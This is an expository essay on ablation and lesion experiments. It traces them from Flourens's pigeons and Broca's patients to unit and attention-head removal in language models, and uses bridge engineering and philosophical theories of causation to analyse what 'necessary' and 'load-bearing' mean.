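# Ablation and Necessity Tests: Finding Which Representations a Mind or Model Depends On

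## Removing a part to see what it does: the basic idea and its terms

A removal test, or ablation, is an experiment in which a researcher disables or deletes part of a system, or some of the information in it, and measures how the system's behaviour changes. Physiologists have done this to animals for two centuries, and when the system is a brain they call the damage a lesion. Researchers use the same procedure on artificial neural networks to find which parts of a network an ability depends on. The removed part, called the component, can be as small as one artificial neuron. It can also be a brain region or, in a theory or argument, a rule or a sentence.

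Subject-verb agreement in English is a good small test case, because a verb has to agree with its subject even when another noun stands between them. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the verb is plural although the nearest noun is singular. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied how a language model, a network trained to predict the next word from the words before it, handles such sentences. Their model was an LSTM, an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time and carries a memory forward. It gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one in 92.0% of sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun in between.

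Then they reran the test with each of the network's 1,300 units fixed at zero, one at a time. With unit 776 at zero, accuracy on those sentences fell to 48.0%, which is about chance (50%). With unit 988 at zero, accuracy on the reverse case (singular subject, plural noun in between) fell from 87.2% to 54.2%. Zeroing any other single unit did not consistently reduce accuracy on the hard sentences to chance, and accuracy on simple sentences such as "the boy greets the guy" fell little whichever unit was removed.

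The step from these numbers to the claim that the network relies on units 776 and 988 rests on a rule, the removal criterion, which comes in two strengths. The weak form is: if removing a component breaks the system's performance on a task, the component is load-bearing for that task. The strong form puts "if and only if" in place of "if", and so adds that a component whose removal does no harm is not load-bearing. In symbols, let $s(M_{-c})$ be the score of system $M$ on the task with component $c$ removed, and let $\tau$ be the score below which the task counts as failed. Then:

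- weak form: $s(M_{-c}) < \tau \Rightarrow c$ is load-bearing
- strong form: $s(M_{-c}) < \tau \Leftrightarrow c$ is load-bearing

The choice of $\tau$ matters. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) repeated the procedure on an Italian network. Removing one unit lowered accuracy on one kind of hard sentence from 0.94 to 0.75, a large loss, but no single removal reduced accuracy to chance.

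The English data are already a problem for the strong form. Removing any single unit did no substantial damage to the network's performance on the simplest sentences, so the strong form implies that none of the 1,300 units is load-bearing for them. Yet the intact network gets those sentences right every time, so something in it must carry the subject's number to the verb. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the information is spread across many units over short distances. These results are consistent with the weak form, which implies nothing about removals that do no harm.

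### How a network computes

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. A language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. These lists then go through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, applies a simple function and passes on the result. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every text. The numbers the layers produce are called activations, and they change with the text. A unit, or neuron, is one slot in a layer's list of activations. Removing unit 776 meant replacing its computed value with zero.

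Nearly all current large language models are transformers. A transformer has one running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which its components add to from the first layer to the last. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens. For example, a head might bring in information about the subject when the next word should be a verb. Feed-forward blocks, or MLPs, work on each token's list separately. After the last layer, the network turns the final list into a score for every possible next token, then turns those scores into probabilities. The experimenter reduces the probabilities to a score on a task.

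Because components add their outputs to the stream, removal is easy to define. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) writes what the $n$ attention heads of one layer add as

$$a=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i\,h_i\,W_i$$

where $h_i$ is the result that head $i$ computes, $W_i$ is the set of weights that converts it to the format of the stream, and $\xi_i$ is a switch. In the intact model every switch is at 1. Setting $\xi_i$ to 0 deletes one head's term and leaves all the learned weights alone. It does not leave the rest of the run alone, though. Later layers take the stream as their input, so they now compute from different numbers, and the change in the final score includes whatever follows from that.

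*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) applied this kind of removal to a transformer with sixteen heads in its first layer. Zeroing four of those heads together lowered accuracy on a test task from 0.843 to 0.151, while zeroing four others left it at 0.847. So the weak form picks out the first four as a group. Zeroing the same four heads one at a time left accuracy at 0.831, 0.807, 0.772 and 0.596. These losses add up to 0.366, about half of the joint loss of 0.692. A researcher who tested heads singly, applied the strong form and counted accuracy below 0.5 as failure would have judged none of the four necessary.

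Single neurons inside a feed-forward block also take input from the stream and add to it: one set of weights detects a pattern, and another determines what the neuron adds when the pattern turns up. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons tied to one particular person or place, and in the model Qwen2.5-7B they found one for Barack Obama. Suppressing it cut their measure of recall for facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123 and left recall for Donald Trump at 0.996. (This was rather more than a removal. They multiplied the neuron's activation by −3, which reverses its output instead of silencing it, and the causal evidence was weaker in the other six models they tried.)

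The Trump figure is an important part of that result. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), masking 3 neurons out of more than 1.1 billion made a model with 72 billion parameters collapse completely. Those neurons meet the weak criterion for arithmetic and for almost anything else the model could do before, so meeting it reveals little about how the model does arithmetic.

### Why finding a representation is not enough

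A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the rest of the system can use. Finding the information is often easy. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from a network's activations. Lakretz and colleagues trained one on the activity of every unit in their LSTM except 776 and 988. It correctly classified the subject as singular or plural for several words after the subject appeared. Around the second noun its answers became wrong, because the remaining units tracked the number of the most recent noun. The probe could therefore read the subject's number from units that could not have carried it to the verb in the hard sentences.

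*A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (2026) calls a signal "present-only" when it can be recovered but there isn't enough evidence that the system uses it. Attention patterns, which show how strongly a head draws on each earlier word, raise the same problem. They are a good source of hypotheses, but *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that establishing which patterns drive the model's behaviour requires an intervention, such as removing the head.

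The same is true of recordings from brains. Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, point out that a neuron which becomes active during remembering might help store or retrieve the memory, but it might also signal familiarity or confidence, or prepare a response.

Philosophers reach a related point by asking how a representation can be mistaken. Suppose a horse in bad light sets off the internal state that dogs normally set off. What makes this a mistaken representation of a dog, and not a correct representation of a dog-or-badly-lit-horse? Listing the state's causes does not answer the question, because both animals are among them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) sets out one influential answer, which appeals to the state's function in the larger system. If this answer is right, we cannot say what a state represents without knowing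 what the rest of the system does with it, and a removal test is one way to find out.

### Where the method came from

The French physiologist Pierre Flourens took up lesion experiments in the early 1820s because he distrusted the existing methods. Earlier researchers had irritated the brain with chemicals, electricity or pressure, and, as Eling and Finger (2019), in *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum*, relate, he objected that they could not tell local effects from distant ones. So he cut. A medical journal's news column of March 1823, *Medical and Physical Intelligence*, describes how he took the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, out of a pigeon slice by slice. After the first slice the bird was slightly weak and hesitant. At the middle layers it walked like a drunk, and in the end it could not hold any fixed position, though it still saw and heard very well. Removing both cerebral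 lobes from a pigeon did almost the opposite. The bird kept its balance, walked when pushed and flew when thrown into the air, but it was blind and, left to itself, stayed in a stupor. (Neuropsychologists now call such a crossed pattern a double dissociation.)

Flourens correctly concluded that the cerebellum coordinates movement. He was less accurate about the cerebrum. The loss there seemed to depend on how much he cut rather than where, and the faculties all disappeared together, which suggested that the cortex works as a uniform mass.

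Flourens's sharpest critic was the anatomist Franz Joseph Gall, who had placed the reproductive instinct in the cerebellum, largely on the evidence of skull shapes. Gall was wrong about the cerebellum, but some of his objections, recorded by Eling and Finger, deserved an answer. He asked how Flourens could remove one part without involving its neighbours, how any surgeon could perform exactly the same operation twice, and why an animal's losing a function along with a piece of brain should show that this piece alone was responsible for it. Flourens himself recognised a further difficulty. According to *Where did the motor function of the cerebellum come from?*, his animals died soon after surgery, and he hoped that better operations would separate the effects of losing the cerebellum from surgical complications.

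In humans, doctors had to wait for disease or accident to cause a lesion. In 1861 Paul Broca examined Louis Victor Leborgne, who had lost his speech at thirty and spent the next 21 years in a Paris hospital. At the autopsy Broca found damage to the lower part of the left frontal lobe. He reported ten further cases in 1863, as *Language and language disorders* recounts. In 1874 Carl Wernicke described language disorders caused by damage elsewhere. One of Wernicke's patients, with a lesion in the left temporal lobe, understood so little speech that some people thought she was deaf. These cases suggested that the location of the damage mattered a good deal, contrary to Flourens's view of a uniform cortex.

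Broca never sectioned Leborgne's brain, however, and the damage went well below the surface. *Affective Prosody and Its Impact on the Neurology of Language* mentions a later CT scan that showed it reaching the insula, the deep white matter and the striatum. In *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.*, Thiebaut de Schotten, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2015) laid the lesion over a map of nerve tracts from 129 healthy adults and found that it also interrupted connections to areas far from the visible damage. They also describe a case from the same year as Leborgne's that was closer to an experiment. Ernest Auburtin had a patient with an open wound to the forehead. When he pressed lightly on the exposed frontal lobe with a blade, the man stopped speaking in the middle of a word, and his speech returned as soon as the pressure ceased.

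Computer science took the word "ablation" from surgery and biology. The AI researcher Allen Newell used it in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition to mean removing components from a program. In 1991, Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice lesioned, or damaged, small neural networks and obtained errors like those of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*).

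In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) adapted a method that neuroscientists use to locate brain regions such as those that process faces. In seven language models, they selected the 1% of units that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences of a given type. Zeroing those units cut accuracy by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for a random 1% of units. The drop from zeroing the selected units ranged from 0.76% in one model to 20.91% in another.

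### Two uses of "ablation"

In machine learning, "ablation" now refers to two procedures. In the first, engineers who have designed a new system, often train it again from scratch without one of its design features, such as a special kind of layer, and compare the two trained systems to learn whether the feature is worth having. In the second, researchers switch off part of a single trained system, without any further training, and record what it can no longer do.

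Training a network without a particular layer can give a different result from switching that layer off after training. A network that never had the layer may learn to do the layer's job elsewhere and score just as well. A network trained with the layer has had no chance to adapt to losing it and may fail badly. The layer can therefore be dispensable as a design feature even though the trained network that contains it depends on it heavily. A removal test is always done on a finished system, as Flourens's was on a grown pigeon.

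### Brains and networks as targets

Two of Gall's objections are much weaker when the target is a network. A researcher can zero one attention head without touching its neighbours, repeat the operation exactly, and run an intact copy and a damaged copy on the same sentences. The researcher can also undo the damage by setting a switch back to 1. Researchers can also study far more cases. Roll and colleagues made 2,528 lesions in five language models of about a billion parameters each and scored 112,426 outputs for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language that follows brain damage.

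Researchers can't do this with patients, because there is no intact copy of the patient, there are usually no test scores from before the damage, and the brain may have had years to adjust. Animal experiments fall in between. Salehjahromi and colleagues compare how researchers can manipulate memory in each kind of system. In rodents, they can label the neurons that took part in learning something and then temporarily silence them. In macaques and humans, drugs and electrical stimulation mostly affect broad circuits, although humans can perform far more complex tasks and describe what they remember. Nobody has yet deleted one memory without changing related knowledge in any of these species or in a language model.

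A lesioned network is not a substitute for a patient. Roll and colleagues found each symptom on their list in at least one of their damaged models, but the symptoms mostly occurred in different proportions than in people with aphasia.

Gall's third objection, that a lost function need not belong to the missing part alone, applies to networks as well as pigeons. Roll and colleagues treat their lesions as a stress test rather than a measure of what each component normally does, partly because removing something can put a network into states that never arose in training. Salehjahromi and colleagues add that even when intervening on one component strongly affects the model's recall of a fact, the fact may not be stored there. The component may instead be one important step in a process that runs through much of the network.

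## What it means for a part to be load-bearing

"Load-bearing" is a builder's term, and bridge engineers have had to work out what it means for parts that might break. In the United States, they have for decades used the term "fracture-critical members" for steel members in tension whose failure would probably bring down some or all of the bridge. The rules for these members date back to the 1967 collapse of the Silver Bridge over the Ohio River, which fell after a single steel bar in its suspension chain snapped (American Institute of Steel Construction, *Steel Bridge Design Handbook*, 2022).

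Another bridge over the same river stayed up when engineers from Purdue University deliberately destroyed a fracture-critical member. The Federal Highway Administration's *Evaluation of Member and Load-Path Redundancy on the US-421 Bridge* describes the experiment. The bridge, which dated from 1921, was available for the test because it was due for demolition. The engineers put 145,000 pounds of sand on one span, a much heavier load than any they had seen in five months of monitoring. Then they used explosives to cut through the main steel member along the bottom of one of the span's two trusses, half of it at a time. The span sagged by less than half an inch. Stress in the matching member of the other truss rose from 9.4 to 11.9 thousand pounds per square inch, and the deck and floor presumably took much of the remaining load.

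Before the blast, the severed member carried weight, probably about as much as its twin. That was its contribution, meaning what it did in the intact system. But it was not necessary, because the bridge stood without it. A strain gauge on the intact bridge can measure the contribution. Finding out whether the bridge needs the member requires severing it or using a very good model, and the engineers' model predicted nearly twice the sag they measured.

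Under the strong form of the removal criterion, a part is load-bearing if and only if removing it breaks the system. If "load-bearing" means "necessary", this is true by definition and adds no information. If it means "contributes", the strong form is false, and the US-421 bridge is a counterexample.

### Necessity as a relation

Whether a bridge needs a particular member depends on the load. The Center for Transportation Research at the University of Texas tested a full-size bridge with a fractured girder. The bridge stood, so the researchers added weight until it collapsed. The girder is necessary for loads between the weight that collapsed the fractured bridge and the weight that would collapse an intact one, and unnecessary for lighter loads.

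Calling a part load-bearing also requires choosing what counts as failure. The Purdue team found no guidance on how much traffic a fractured bridge should be able to hold. The *Steel Bridge Design Handbook* says that engineers interpret "failure", "probably" and "collapse" in the official definitions differently, and so disagree about which members are fracture-critical.

The same choices come up in any removal test, so it helps to write them all down. Let $s_T(M,X)$ be the score of system $M$ on task $T$ with inputs $X$. Let $M_{c\leftarrow r}$ be the same system after someone replaces the output of component $c$ with the value $r$ and leaves everything else to respond. Then $c$ is necessary for $T$, on inputs $X$, with replacement value $r$ and threshold $\tau$, when

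$$s_T(M,X)\ \ge\ \tau \quad\text{and}\quad s_T(M_{c\leftarrow r},X)\ <\ \tau$$

So "the model needs this head" is shorthand for a claim about a component $c$, a task $T$, inputs $X$, a replacement value $r$ and a threshold $\tau$. In the bridge example, $c$ was the steel member, $T$ was holding up the deck, $X$ was the sand, $r$ was an empty gap and $\tau$ was collapse. Changing any one of the five can change the verdict, even if the system stays the same. For example, the neuron for Barack Obama in Qwen2.5-7B was necessary for the task of recalling facts about Obama, but not for the task of recalling facts about Donald Trump.

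In *The Gradient-Causal Gap*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers to sort lists of three to seven numbers, starting each one from a different random state. Each had 20 removable components, 16 attention heads and 4 feed-forward blocks. Ye then tested them on longer lists than any they had trained on, replacing a component's output with its average value. The main aim was to check a shortcut. Engineers often estimate a component's importance from its gradient, which measures how sharply the model's error responds to small changes in the component's weights, because this takes much less computation than removing components one by one. The shortcut worked fairly well for reversing a list, where gradients and removal effects had a rank correlation of 0.73, but for sorting the correlation was 0.32.

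One of the sorting networks sorted 65.0% of nine-number lists correctly. When Ye removed two components that had large gradients but little measured effect, accuracy rose to 68.5%. Removing three components of the same type from the same network lowered accuracy on training-type lists from 92% to 86%. If the network must sort at least 60% of nine-number lists and 90% of training-type lists, the three components are necessary for training-type lists, and the two are unnecessary for nine-number lists and slightly harmful. This network alone would be weak evidence, because the two groups differ in size and a gain of 3.5 points is small.

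Another of Ye's networks is a more convincing example. Ye chose three components of this type, partly because they had a weak effect on long lists, and removing them cut accuracy on ordinary lists from 91% to 52%. A researcher who ran only the long-list test would have missed this drop. Across the nine networks in this comparison, accuracy on ordinary lists rose in five and fell in four.

### A lamp with two batteries

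Redundancy is easier to think about in a system small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a system runs if A works and at least one of B and C works:

$$\text{runs} = A \wedge (B \vee C)$$

For example, a circuit might have a lamp (A) and two batteries (B and C), each strong enough to light the lamp alone. All three work, so the lamp starts out lit. A lit lamp scores 1 and a dark one scores 0, and the effect of a removal is the drop in the score. Removing the lamp has an effect of 1. Removing either battery alone has an effect of 0, but removing both has an effect of 1.

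Suppose a lamp runs on two identical batteries connected in parallel, either of which could light it alone. Each battery supplies half the current, so both contribute, but neither is necessary. Removing one battery at a time therefore suggests that the lamp depends on neither, and a researcher would have to remove both to see that it needs at least one.

Philosophers and lawyers know this difficulty from the but-for test, which asks whether the outcome would have happened without the supposed cause. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, formally defines $X$ as a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome occurred and some other value of $X$ would have prevented it. A single removal is a but-for test that tries only one other value of $X$. Dyrkolbotn thinks the test can hardly be wrong when it identifies something as a cause, but it identifies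 too few causes.

The choice of "some other value" can change whether a part counts as necessary. In Dyrkolbotn's main example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a whole one, and Bob dies. If Julie's alternative was to give nothing, Bob would have lived, so her dose is a but-for cause. If the least she could have given was half a dose, her half and Jane's would still have killed him, so her dose is not a but-for cause. Julie does the same thing in both versions, and only the alternative differs. In a removal test, the alternative is the replacement value.

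### Insufficient but necessary parts

In *Causes and Conditions*, J. L. Mackie (1965) tried to define causes without requiring them to be necessary. His example is a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for the fire, because an overturned oil stove could have started one. It was not sufficient either, because the fire also required something flammable nearby and no working sprinkler overhead. But it was part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient, and the rest of the set would not have been sufficient without it. Mackie called this an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

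The lamp has two minimal sufficient conditions, A with B and A with C. Each set is enough to light the lamp and has no unneeded members. The lamp is lit exactly when $(A\wedge B)\vee(A\wedge C)$ is true. B is an INUS condition because neither A nor B lights the lamp alone, but together they do. The same is true of C. A also qualifies, since Mackie explicitly allows an INUS condition to appear in every sufficient set and so to be necessary. The definition therefore includes both batteries, which single removals missed.

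Mackie's account of what people mean when they say one event caused another is stricter, though. He suggests that such a statement often implies that no rival sufficient condition was present at the time. The experts who blame the short circuit, for example, have checked that nobody knocked over a stove. If B and C are both connected, neither meets this requirement, because the other battery completes its own sufficient set. A meets it, because every set that could light the lamp contains A.

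Mackie gives an example of a case like A from cricket. A wicket-keeper who is also a good batsman gets injured. The team loses his runs, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either would have been enough to lose the match, but the injury caused both, so Mackie accepts that it caused the defeat.

So Mackie's definition helps identify which redundant parts can play a role, but it is much less helpful for identifying which of them produced the result on a particular occasion. Researchers studying a trained network usually want to know both. Regularity theories such as Mackie's have also become less popular since David Lewis proposed a counterfactual analysis of causation in 1973, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021).

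### Working together or waiting in reserve

There are two ways to wire the lamp so that neither battery is necessary. Both batteries can supply current at once, which philosophers call overdetermination. Or a switch can connect C only when B dies, which they call preemption because B keeps C from acting while it works. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit it together, the breakage is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock breaks it first, her throw preempts Billy's, which would have broken the bottle had Suzy missed.

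Removing any one part gives the same result under both wirings, and so does removing both batteries. To tell the wirings apart, someone has to check whether current is flowing from C in the intact system, or remove B and watch whether C switches on.

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern built on Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of causation, which separates the two cases. The first step is to test for dependence under a changed background. The lamp does not depend on battery B when both batteries are running, but it would if battery C were dead. That is enough to suggest that B is a cause.

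Taken alone, this move would also count the standby battery, C, as a cause, because the lamp would depend on C if B were dead. So Halpern and Pearl also require that the lamp stay lit under the changed background even if steps on the path from the supposed cause to the lamp return to their values in the actual run. In the actual run, no current came from C. If B is dead and the current from C is held at zero, the lamp goes out, so C fails the check and is not a cause. B passes it under either wiring.

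Chockler and Halpern then turn this yes-or-no notion into a number. Let $N$ be the smallest number of changes to the rest of the situation after which the outcome depends on the component. The component's degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

and a component that is not a cause gets 0. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote decided the result, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. At 6 to 5, each winning vote is already decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1. The lamp comes out like this:

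| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing it alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| But-for cause | yes | no | no |
| INUS condition | yes | yes | yes |
| Responsibility, both batteries supplying current | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Responsibility, C on standby | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

People seem to share the intuition behind Chockler and Halpern's measure. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of how people explain things, treats responsibility as a degree of necessity and describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. The measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility within a group better than a plain counterfactual model did.

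Responsibility measures how close a component is to being necessary, not how much it contributes. A battery that supplies 90% of the current and one that supplies 10% both score 1/2 if either could light the lamp alone. Shapley values, from game theory, instead average a component's effect over all combinations of the others. Calculating responsibility also assumes that the system's structure is already known, which is usually what a researcher running removal tests on a network is trying to discover.

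The theories also disagree about some cases. Jane's half dose made no difference to whether Bob died, because Julie's dose was lethal on its own. Dyrkolbotn reports that Jane's dose is a cause of the death under Halpern and Pearl's first two definitions but not under Halpern's later one. If only doses above some size count as causes, any choice of threshold looks arbitrary. Dyrkolbotn therefore treats anything that makes a causal contribution, however small, as a cause. This includes Jane's dose, but it makes "cause" a much weaker word than "necessary".

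### Why single removals miss redundant causes

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that researchers who study neural networks rely on the but-for test and so overlook redundant causes. Most of their causal methods change one component and measure how much the output changes. If two components do the same job, changing either one alone has little effect on the output, so the researcher leaves both out of the explanation.

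This problem also affects networks, whose activations vary continuously instead of switching on and off like the lamp. Suppose two neurons feed a unit whose output follows the logistic curve $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which levels off at 1, and each neuron adds 5 to $x$. With both active, the unit's output is 0.99995. Removing either one lowers it only to 0.993, so a researcher who ignores effects smaller than 0.01 would discard both neurons. But removing both together lowers the output to 0.5.

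Rocks seldom hit a bottle at the same instant, but similar cases may be common in a network, because a layer computes many neurons' outputs in parallel and some of those outputs are likely to have similar effects. Mueller points out that engineers can delete large parts of trained networks, or train smaller networks to imitate them, without much loss of performance, which suggests that much of what the networks contain is duplicated. Some kinds of information may be duplicated more than others. If so, the components that ablation misses are a biased sample, and a researcher could repeatedly overlook the same kind of feature.

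Preemption also occurs in language models, where some attention heads, known as backup heads, do more when another head is removed. Mueller writes that ordinary removals would find the first head and miss its backup. That can be right only if the backup compensates for just part of the loss. If it compensated fully, removing either head alone would have no effect, so the test would miss both, as with the lamp and its standby battery.

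Testing every combination of components would settle the matter, but there are too many. Ye's small networks have only 20 components but more than a million combinations. The 1,300-unit LSTM that learned subject-verb agreement has 844,350 pairs of units, before counting larger sets. Mueller suggests some less demanding measures, such as testing on more varied inputs, building up sets of components step by step, and switching components on as well as off. A component would then count as a cause if removing it weakens the behaviour, or if activating it where it was inactive produces the behaviour.

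This works well on the lamp. With A in place and both batteries disconnected, the lamp is dark. Connecting either B or C lights it, so each battery has an effect of 1, whereas removing it had an effect of 0. But the result depends on the starting point, because connecting a battery does nothing if A is also missing.

Mueller also warns against assuming that necessity carries through a chain of causes. A hiker sees a boulder rolling down, ducks and survives. Ducking was necessary for survival, and the boulder was necessary for ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, an early component can be necessary for a later one, and the later one for the output, without the early component being necessary for the output.

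Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, a small language model. An earlier study of how the model continues numbered lists found a feature (a pattern of activation that people can interpret) that promotes the next item in a sequence. The study's diagram showed nothing feeding into this feature, because the researchers had scored every component by its effect on the model's final prediction. Mueller repeated the analysis but scored components by their effect on the feature itself, and found a sequence of earlier steps, starting with features for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for rising sequences. In terms of the five-part definition, Mueller changed the task, and components that had looked irrelevant became part of the explanation.

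The argument proves that single removals can miss components that matter, but how much they miss in practice was still an open question when Mueller wrote. Nobody had yet shown true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them changes the output measurably.

### The dispute over "necessary and sufficient"

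Biologists have long tested parts both by removing them and by switching them on, and they call a part that passes both tests "necessary and sufficient". The phrase appears in about 3,500 papers a year across genetics, cell biology and neuroscience, according to Nature's *The phrase 'necessary and sufficient' blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018).

In logic, "necessary" and "sufficient" have fixed meanings. If being an elephant guarantees having a trunk, then being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk, and having a trunk is necessary for being an elephant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* calls this the standard theory and explains why it describes causes poorly. If you open a locked door, someone can infer that you used the key, but opening the door did not cause you to use it.

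Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*, judge biologists' use of the phrase "necessary and sufficient" by its logical meaning. Fruit flies need the gene *eyeless* to develop a retina, and papers often describe the gene as necessary and sufficient for one. Taken literally, this means that a retina will form wherever *eyeless* is present, which is false because other genes are also needed.

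Neuroscientists define a command neuron as one that is necessary and sufficient to start a behaviour. Very few neurons meet that standard. The Mauthner cell, which triggers a fast escape reflex in fish and amphibians, has failed to qualify, and some researchers now doubt that command neurons exist at all. Yoshihara and Yoshihara see this as practical damage caused by the definition, and would rather call such parts "indispensable and inducing".

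Anderson and Sternberg (2019) replied in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"* that nobody uses "necessary and sufficient" in the logical sense. They write that geneticists use the phrase to report the results of two experiments. A gene is necessary for a process if disabling it stops the process. It is sufficient if making it more active, or active in a new place, makes the process happen in excess or where it otherwise wouldn't. A gene can pass either test and fail the other. When geneticists call a gene sufficient, they assume the rest of the organism is present.

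This is a fair defence of the wording, and a small change to "sufficient, given these conditions" would answer most of the logical complaint. The lamp shows why the conditions have to be stated. A and B are each sufficient given the other, but no single part is sufficient on its own.

Anderson and Sternberg accept one difficulty that matters more for brains than for genes. A geneticist disables and activates the same gene, but a neuroscientist usually silences and activates a population of neurons, and the cells needed for a behaviour may not be the ones that can trigger it. They therefore recommend saying that neurons are necessary and sufficient "as a population". The problem can arise with as few as two neurons. One pair controls feeding in fruit flies, and they note that activating either neuron might be enough to start feeding, while stopping it might require silencing both. If so, the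 pair would be a biological version of B and C.

Yoshihara and Yoshihara also object that necessity can be trivial. An animal may stop fighting if the neurons that move its legs are destroyed, but that doesn't make them neurons for aggression. Anderson and Sternberg answer by distinguishing permissive causes from instructive ones. Fuel is permissive because a car can't move without it but goes no faster on a full tank than on a half-full one. The accelerator is instructive because pressing it harder makes the car go faster.

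A network may fail without a component because the component helps decide the answer, or only because it keeps the network running. A removal test can't tell these cases apart, which seriously limits even the weak form of the removal criterion. A car, for example, won't move without fuel or without an accelerator. To distinguish their roles, we have to increase each one and see whether the car's behaviour changes with it.

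Both sides agree that a harmless removal does not show a part to be unimportant. Yoshihara and Yoshihara make the point, and Anderson and Sternberg "couldn't agree more". They think a harmless lesion shows only that the structure plays no essential role, meaning one that other parts cannot take over. For example, several studies had argued that animals can retrieve memories without the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, yet *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes it as sufficient for retrieval. The paper warns that anyone who planned experiments from the earlier literature alone could have overlooked this. It would call a brain area dispensable only for a defined set of conditions.

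Grace Lindsay accepts that removal and activation experiments are useful but doubts that their results should be described in terms of necessity and sufficiency. In The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study*, she points out that early researchers who studied necessary and sufficient neurons worked on simple invertebrate circuits, where a neuron might be only a connection or two away from the movement it produced. In a mammal, much more circuitry lies between the activated neurons and the animal's behavior. Chemical signals can change how that circuitry responds, and researchers usually cannot measure its state. A second laboratory with a slightly different setup may therefore find that the same neurons are no longer sufficient. Both results can be correct because the laboratories tested different conditions, even though neither could specify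 what those conditions were.

Stating the conditions under which a claim holds would deal with part of this problem, and Lindsay writes that sufficiency "is always a conditional claim". Her deeper complaint is that the words "necessary" and "sufficient" encourage scientists to treat a behaviour as a thing with a list of requirements rather than a process in which many parts affect one another. She wants them to build models that reproduce the process and the ways it can change.

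## Information that is present and information that is used

Removing a component removes everything it does. If one attention head carries both the number of the subject (singular or plural) and the tense of the sentence, zeroing the head removes both, and a fall in accuracy could come from either loss. To find out whether the network uses the number, a researcher needs a way to remove that information without removing the whole head, so that the tense stays in place. The researcher also needs a clear idea of the difference between containing information and using it.

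### Carried, useful, usable and used

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compare what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by "representation" and separate four properties an internal state can have. A state carries information about something if the two vary together. In this weak sense, a person's heart rate carries information about how excited they are. The information is useful if it bears on the system's goals. A rat searching a maze for food needs to know where it is, but usually not what the walls feel like. The information is in a usable format if the rest of the system could read it. The signals that leave the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process them much further before the object's identity is easy to read. Finally, a state is used if it affects later processing or behaviour.

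Researchers often count information as usable if a linear decoder, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, can extract it. This is a guess about what the rest of the system can do. It can underestimate the system, because single neurons can perform nonlinear operations, or overestimate it, because each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others.

A state can carry relevant information in a readable format without affecting anything. Suppose someone watches a field of moving dots and has to judge which way the field is drifting overall. Many states in their nervous system carry information about the directions of single dots and clusters of dots that could help, but perhaps only some of those states influence the judgement. To find out which, a researcher has to intervene. For example, brain scans show that activity in the fusiform face area carries information about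 whether a person is looking at a face, but they don't show that the brain uses it. The evidence for that comes from electrical stimulation of the area, which makes people see something like a face, and from damage to it, which impairs face recognition but spares other visual abilities.

Baker and colleagues don't think every study of representation should have to demonstrate use. Someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound has stored a pattern that is of little use to them yet but may matter once they learn the language. Still, researchers can easily claim more than their evidence supports. In an informal poll at a 2024 neuroscience conference, some researchers placed their published work at a weaker level than their own thinking about representation, and none placed it at a stronger one.

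Showing that a system uses a state doesn't settle what the state represents. Biologists have known for decades that the optic tectum, a region of the frog's brain, responds to small dark moving spots and helps trigger the frog's strike at prey. They still disagree about whether it represents food or small moving objects.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into tests for language models. She divides a network at one layer. The part before it converts an input $s$ into activations $h(s)$, and the part after it converts $h(s)$ into an output. She then proposes three criteria for saying that the activations represent a property $Z$, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb:

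- Information: the activations carry information about $Z$.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about $Z$ on a particular input.

Harding offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a full definition.

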